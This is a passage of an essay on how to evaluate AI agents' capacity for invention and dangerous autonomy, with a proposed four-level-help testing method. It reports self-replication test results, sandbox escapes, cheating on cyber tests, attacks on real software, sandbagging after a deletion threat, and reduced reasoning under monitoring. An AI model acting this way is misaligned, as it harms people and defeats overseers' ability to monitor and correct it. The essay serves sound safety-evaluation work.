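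The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also tested work that requires judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best designs were now "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had been clearly below it.

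The gap in judgement is only partly reassuring about dangerous autonomy. An agent can tell at once whether it has got into an account or started a copy of itself, so it can improve at such steps by trial and error. It usually can't tell whether a defender has noticed it or whether it has understood the defences, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face made mistakes of this kind.

### Unaided research at OpenAI

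Agents do much worse at real work inside AI companies than METR's horizons might suggest. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

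Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

This is a clear example of a jagged profile, but it doesn't measure an innovation gap. Much of the code that serves models requires skill rather than invention, and the two kinds of work may differ in length. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise since March understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder tasks as they came to trust them, and overstates it if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

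With the two October rates, the formula for P gives a 50% chance at a little over two hours and an 80% chance at about 15 minutes. The 80% estimate is rough because 15 minutes is far outside the range of the data. But it is close to a figure in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in real jobs. Naam, a technology writer, used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. He puts OpenAI's internal figure 133 times lower, at about 12 minutes. When he compared estimates for the same models, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

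Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job an employer can safely hand over, since an employer wants each job done. The comparison is less useful for judging danger, because some attackers need far less than an 80% success rate. An attacker who can run a thousand copies of a model may need only one to succeed.

Some research tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect agent could not succeed on 80% of them, however short the tasks. That would make real agents look further behind than they are.

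### Can agents copy themselves?

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into parts. These include getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting a copy on another computer and keeping it running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, but in only 9 groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers and copy weights from weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Because of these weak steps, the institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they already had many of the necessary abilities.

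Models improved quickly on those weak steps. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because the tests were simpler than the real world.

Results also depend on how many steps the tester supplies. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two freely available models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models had direct access to their own files and didn't have to get past any security or pay for a computer. The experiment showed that they could do the copying, which isn't the hardest part of self-replication.

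An agent trying to replicate itself could use existing free software to run models, so OpenAI's 25% success rate for code that serves models is weak evidence of another obstacle to self-replication. Here the difference between using a tool and making one counts against the reassuring argument, because a weakness in making a tool matters little when a ready-made version is available.

All the models in these tests are now old. According to Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*, METR expects rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission, to become substantially more robust within months. This prediction is based on a pilot study, so it is weaker evidence than new tests would be.

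### Will the remaining gaps last?

How much a capability gap delays dangerous autonomy depends more on how fast the gap is closing than on how wide it is. Suppose the odds of success at the hard step double at regular intervals. Going from an 8% chance of success to 50% then takes about three and a half doublings. That is 14 months if the odds double every four months, and three and a half years if they double once a year. Starting from 4% instead of 8% adds only one doubling.

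Forecasters therefore need to know the rate of improvement, which a single test can't measure. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in eight months, much faster than in either of these examples. A forecaster who took the March scores to show a lasting inability to explore would have been wrong by autumn.

Another gap, in what models can do without writing out their reasoning, closed years ahead of schedule. Models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people something to monitor. An earlier forecast had models reaching a 30-minute time horizon without written reasoning around the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is shaky because Astra got almost everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the calculation adds ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumes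 that Astra would fail them all. But even the low end would be well ahead of the forecast.

Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has sped up too. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code, using a score that falls as predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Better predictions don't prove that a model is more inventive, but pretraining contributes to nearly everything a model does, so progress there could narrow gaps that nobody is working on.

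The gaps that have closed fastest may be a poor basis for predicting how fast the others will close, because they tend to be in tasks that a computer can score. By contrast, when a model chooses a research question, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

People who expect lasting bottlenecks put more weight on this kind of work. Naam argues that real jobs are much messier than benchmarks, and that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

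Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He relies on METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, though he accepts that bottlenecks could still appear.

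EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably produced much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

Naam and Mowshowitz could both be largely right about what they measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from benchmarks, while Naam's evidence comes from ordinary work. Naam and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether improvement on benchmarks will soon carry over to ordinary work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so new data may not settle the disagreement quickly.

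Current weakness at steps that give an agent quick, clear feedback will probably delay dangerous autonomy by months rather than many years. Weakness at steps that depend on judgement could delay it much longer, but the evidence is too thin to count on that. A plan that needs only steps with quick, clear feedback could become feasible while models are still bad at designing experiments or weighing arguments.

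### What companies observe and what they expect

Companies' safety policies set thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based only on abilities a company has already observed may trigger those safeguards too late. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. By the time the safeguard is ready, horizons will be about three times longer. To have it in place before agents can do 40-hour tasks, the company would have to start building it when they can do tasks that take about 13 hours.

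The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two kinds of evidence for its highest level of AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is several months in which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would already have gone through months of very rapid progress.

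Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development, and the threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

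This rule suits gaps that can close within months better, because the company doesn't have to wait for the weakest step to disappear. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a company's expectations. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the acceleration, which leaves the public unable to judge whether the company expects too much or too little.

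## How should capability evaluations test for invention?

An agent may fail a test of invention because it never thought of the tool it needed, because it thought of the tool but couldn't make it, or because it assumed it had to use the tools already there. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters for safety. An agent that failed only because of that assumption might make a tool as soon as a user suggests it.

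Psychologists separate such cases by setting the same problem with different amounts of help. Evaluators can do the same with agents, and in one way more easily, because they can start each attempt with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier attempts. They also need controls, since an agent can succeed without inventing anything.

### Six principles for testing unfamiliar minds

Babies and animals can't explain how they solved a problem, so the psychologists who study them have developed indirect ways to find out. In a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers neglect these methods. Mitchell published her advice in *AI Magazine* in 2026 as six principles, which in brief are:

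1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in things that aren't human.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls that test the alternatives.
3. Vary the problems to see whether the ability survives changes that shouldn't matter.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and take negative results seriously.

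Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, shows why an evaluation needs the right control. People first suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 accepted his abilities as genuine. The trainer's absence ruled out a hoax by the trainer, but not the unintended cues from questioners that Oskar Pfungst later discovered. Pfungst couldn't stop giving these cues himself, even when he tried. An AI evaluator can also give away the answer by accident, for example by leaving a file in the test folder whose name reveals the trick.

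*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's written version of the talk, also describes a long dispute about whether babies prefer helpful puppets. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that pushed a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team's first author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

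Mitchell wants AI researchers to challenge each other's results in this way. But the dispute took 17 years, and no AI model stays current for nearly that long. Evaluators therefore need to check the obvious rival explanations in their first test.

Mitchell takes the comparison with aliens from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who suggests testing language models with methods researchers use on children. She also credits Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who argue for borrowing from research on animals, and Sunayana Rane and colleagues, who propose five principles. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarises the five, and four overlap heavily with Mitchell's. The fifth is to suit the test to the system's senses and limitations, for example by not relying on pictures if a model processes images poorly.

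### Right answers with the wrong rule

Mitchell's group applied these ideas to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule as well as the finished grid, then classified the rules by hand.

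In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a complicated rule about which values were rarest and got the right answer by luck.

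OpenAI's o3 completed 75.6% of the grids correctly when it received them as text and could run Python code, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In her talk, Mitchell puts the figure for the models at roughly 30%.

If we count only correct answers given with the intended rule, o3's score falls to about 55%. The human score is harder to adjust because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People would score about 68% if all of those rules were the intended ones and 54% if none were, so their advantage over o3 could be anything from 13 points to nothing. People also saw pictures, while the models saw numbers. People working from numbers might use the same shortcuts as the models, but nobody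 has tested this.

With pictures, the models' accuracy instead understated their grasp of the rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but completed only 29% of the grids correctly. All three models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The method still applies, because a score that counts only right answers can also overstate or understate a newer model's grasp of the rules.

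### Four levels of help

The hook experiments suggest that an evaluator could test for invention by giving the agent the same problem at four levels of help and reporting the success rate at each.

| Level | In the hook task | What a gain over the previous level suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The child gets a straight pipe cleaner | |
| General hint | The experimenter says the child can make something | The solver hadn't realised that making a tool was allowed or worthwhile |
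| Finished tool shown | The child sees a hook, but not how to bend one | The solver hadn't imagined the tool |
| Full demonstration | The child watches someone bend a hook | The solver hadn't worked out how to make the tool |

If U, H, T and D are the success rates at the four levels, the innovation gap is

D − U = (H − U) + (T − H) + (D − T)

The formula divides the gap into parts due to not trying, not having the idea, and not knowing how to carry it out. Failures that remain after the demonstration (1 − D) have some other cause, such as clumsiness or a badly designed task.

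Children usually go through the levels of help in order, moving on only if they fail. This is practical, but a child who succeeds after seeing the hook has also had more time and practice than one who succeeds unaided. Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving each fresh copy of an agent only one level of help, with the same limits on time and computing. The help should then be the only difference between the groups.

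### A missing file converter

Suppose a cookery club asks an agent to move 300 recipes to a new website that accepts only spreadsheets. The recipes are in one large file from an old program, in a format the evaluators invented for the test. The instructions mention a converter, but it isn't on the computer, and the agent has no internet access. The computer does have a viewer that opens the old file and prints one recipe at a time.

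One solution is to have the viewer print to a text file instead of paper. The agent can then write a short script that does this for all 300 recipes and sorts the text into columns. This puts the print function to a new use and requires a new tool, the script.

At the second level of help, the instructions add that the agent may make its own tools. At the third, the agent watches a finished script process another file. It sees pages of text appear one after another, then a spreadsheet, but not the code. At the fourth, it sees the commands and code for a smaller recipe file and has to write a version for its own file. A checking program compares every finished spreadsheet with the correct one.

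The scores below are invented. They imagine two agents, with 100 fresh runs of each agent in each row.

| Invented success rates | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual converter present | 98% | 97% |
| Unaided | 12% | 12% |
| General hint | 19% | 71% |
| Finished tool shown | 76% | 78% |
| Full demonstration | 93% | 93% |

Both agents have an innovation gap of 81 percentage points, so a test with only the unaided and demonstration levels would make them look the same. Agent A gains most from seeing the finished tool, like the older children who could make a hook once they had seen one, whereas Agent B gains most from a sentence that contains no information about the solution. So Agent B could already solve the problem in most runs but for some reason didn't try.

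An evaluator worried about danger should treat B as the more capable agent, since anyone can type that sentence, but an employer might find the two agents equally useless until someone rewrites the instructions.

With 100 runs at each level, chance could easily produce small differences in the table, such as A's seven-point gain from the hint, but not B's gain of 59 points. The runs also all use one problem, which an agent might solve because it happens to know a lot about old recipe programs. To draw conclusions about invention in general, evaluators would need perhaps 20 quite different problems, with several runs of each.

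### Controls for the converter test

The row with the usual converter present shows that both agents can do the rest of the job. It also serves as a control, because the clever action is unnecessary when the usual converter is available. The tests of Betty the crow lacked this control. If an agent still prints recipes through the viewer when it has a working converter, the printing looks more like a habit than a response to the problem.

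Evaluators should also check whether the solution is in the training data. A company can search its own training text, but outsiders usually can't, so they have to write new problems. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new ConceptARC puzzles, partly because the originals have been public since 2023.

An invented file format only partly solves this, because a model can adapt answers to similar problems, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Many people have printed to a file to get data out of an old program, and some have surely written about it. The evaluator can ask a fresh copy of the model, without showing it any recipes, how to extract data from a program that has no export button. If it suggests printing to a file, the trick was already in its repertoire. Success in the main test would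 then show that the agent can recall the trick when needed, which is useful but is not invention.

Evaluators can test whether the ability depends on irrelevant details by renaming the viewer, shuffling the files or adding a distracting fact to the instructions. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* cites a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers could change the scores. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, five of which were rather small. The size doesn't affect the count, but researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such details. These details may affect newer models less, which an evaluator can easily check.

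A transfer task changes the problem but keeps the principle. After the demonstration, the agent might get an address book that it can open only in a program for printing labels. An agent that copied the recipe script without understanding it will probably get stuck, much as children who had made a pipe-cleaner hook didn't build one from dowels.

Mondorf and colleagues test a simpler ability, applying the same rule repeatedly. Each of their 1,600 puzzles has ten test grids. The best of the freely available models they tried completed 63% of the grids correctly but got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance at every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so it had probably learned some rules thoroughly and others hardly at all.

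The last control is to score how the agent succeeded as well as whether it did. CreativityBench does this in a small way by requiring the right part of the right object. A person or another model has to read the record of each run, because an agent might produce a perfect spreadsheet by finding the answer file that the checking program uses.

This is a realistic worry. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a study of cybersecurity tests used shortcuts or forbidden actions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one test that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluators' systems, which set off a security alert.

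Whether such a run counts as a success depends on the purpose of the test. Finding the answer file doesn't show whether an agent can invent a converter. It does show that the agent can find a way around an obstacle, so an evaluator who is testing for danger should record the run rather than discard it. The same applies to an agent that ignores the viewer and decodes the recipe file byte by byte, since it has solved the problem by a harder method than the evaluators intended.

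An agent's own explanation is useful but not conclusive evidence about its method. Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules matched their finished grids in over 90% of the cases they examined. However, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

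### An average or a single success?

A company that wants an agent to convert files every night needs to know how often the agent succeeds under ordinary conditions, but a test for dangerous capabilities has to account for someone who needs the agent to succeed only once.

The same runs can give both scores. Evaluators often report "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate is

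pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Agent A succeeded unaided in 12 of 100 invented runs. Its pass@1 is 12%, but its pass@10 is about 74%. Nobody would hire it to move recipes, yet someone who could run it ten times and keep the best result would usually get a good spreadsheet.

An evaluation with only a few runs can easily miss a behaviour that matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the test that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have about a 30% chance of seeing no such actions.

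Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. If it fails all of n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 3/n, or 3% after 100 failures.

Repeated runs also matter for less alarming tests. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the average scores hardly changed, but a given model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. One run of each puzzle was enough to estimate the average, but not to determine how a model solves any particular puzzle.

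Tests for dangerous capabilities also need strong elicitation, which means finding the conditions in which the agent does best. These may include better memory, more time to reason, useful software or further training. The effect can be large and hard to predict. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on ConceptARC puzzles from 5.6% to 29.2% when they were presented as images, but made no useful difference when they were presented as text.

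Elicitation differs from the later levels of help because it doesn't give away the solution. A general hint is a borderline case, since it contains no answer but indicates what kind of answer to look for. Evaluators should therefore measure the unaided level twice, once under ordinary conditions and once under the best conditions they can provide.

Which level matters most depends on the threat. A skilled criminal can demonstrate a method to the agent, so the score after a demonstration is a better guide to misuse by experts. For what an agent might do on its own, the unaided score is more informative, at least until one copy of the agent finds a method and shares it with the others.

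Evaluations should count refusals separately from failures. In December 2026 AISI published tests in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the 45% would have been about 16%, and the model would have looked hardly more capable than its predecessors. Refusals are evidence of how a model behaves, but an attacker may find a way to prevent them.

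### Models that recognise a test

A child in the hook task knows that the tube and bucket are some sort of test and usually tries to do well, but evaluators can't assume that a model will try. In another of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. That doesn't mean it believed it was, or acted on that belief. But because the thought came up in nearly every run, the test can't show how the model behaves without it.

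AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider trend. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for test awareness.

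The main worry for tests of invention is that a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to o3, which included a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted failing ones, though nobody had told it to protect itself.

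In that test, the researchers had given the model a motive to underperform. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI's report is a year old, and its conclusion may not hold for newer models.

Sandbagging makes failures harder to interpret than successes. An agent that builds the converter has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the test, but an agent that fails may have been unable or unwilling. A model that withheld effort at every level of help would have low scores and a narrow innovation gap, just like one that lacked the ability altogether.

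The procedure can help evaluators distinguish an agent that can't do a task from one that is holding back. An agent that writes complicated software every day but fails to copy a 20-line script after a full demonstration deserves suspicion. Evaluators can also present the task both as a numbered test question and in the middle of ordinary office work. If the success rate is much lower on the test question, the agent may be holding back.

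Scoring the reasoning would have caught o3, which worked out the right answers before giving wrong ones. This check may become less dependable because, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. AISI has also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. Even with these checks, a failed test is not safe to rely on by itself. Anthropic seems to agree, since its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

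Evaluators should treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated, as Järviniemi and colleagues advise. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

### What the tests would cost

Testing 20 problems at four levels of help, with 100 runs of each combination, takes 8,000 runs. At an illustrative $5 a run, that costs $40,000, not counting any controls. A large AI company can afford this, but it is a lot for a university laboratory.

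Rare successes are much more expensive to rule out. To be reasonably sure that an agent succeeds in fewer than one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 failures in a row. At $5 a run, that would cost $15,000 for one problem at one level. But Mitchell cites an estimate of nearly $5,000 per puzzle for an early version of o3 on a related test, and 3,000 runs at that price would cost nearly $15 million.

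Testing for invention also takes a lot of people's time. For ConceptARC, one member of Beger's team classified each rule and a second reviewed it. When four of them classified a sample independently, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average. Beger and colleagues doubt that this kind of scoring could cover much larger sets of puzzles, and hope that AI judges will become reliable enough to do it. Writing new problems is starting to take less work. Mondorf and colleagues' program produced puzzles automatically, though people still had to review them all and found faults in 6.2%.

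Evaluators can save money by testing the unaided and demonstration levels first. If an agent nearly always succeeds unaided, the levels in between are unnecessary. If it nearly always fails after a demonstration, they will probably reveal little, and the money is better spent on finding out why the demonstration didn't work. The middle levels are worth paying for when the agent succeeds much more often after a demonstration than unaided. For dangerous abilities, most of the remaining budget should go towards elicitation and repeated runs, even if that means testing fewer problems.

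### Do these methods assume a human-like mind?

Some researchers think tests of AI should not come from psychology. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to giving models standardised intelligence and personality tests and interpreting the scores as human-like traits. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that directly applying simple adaptations of cognitive science experiments to AI will fail because AI systems are so unlike people and animals.

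The objection is strong against scores from tests designed for people. A person who passes a medical licensing exam can probably do many things the exam doesn't test, because of how people learn medicine. A model may have learned very differently, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can do those other things.

It is a weaker objection to borrowing the studies' controls. Pfungst allowed that a horse might not think like a person, and changed one condition at a time until he found what its answers depended on. Evaluators can do the same with any kind of system by removing the converter, renaming the viewer and trying a second problem.

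The four levels of help rest on an assumption from research on children that more help makes success more likely. That isn't always true even of children, who did worse when they had an oversized hook to work with. A long demonstration might distract a model or lead it to copy details that don't fit its own file. Evaluators can check this by running every level. If an agent does better unaided than after a demonstration, the subtraction no longer has its intended meaning, and they should report the four scores without it.

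A harder problem is that test designers tend to look for abilities that people have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework that describes AI systems in relation to human cognitive abilities. Such a framework could miss an ability that has no human counterpart. Scoring only the outcome helps a little, because an agent that moves the recipes in an unexpected way still passes. But evaluators have to think of the task first, and they are less likely to set one that no person could do.
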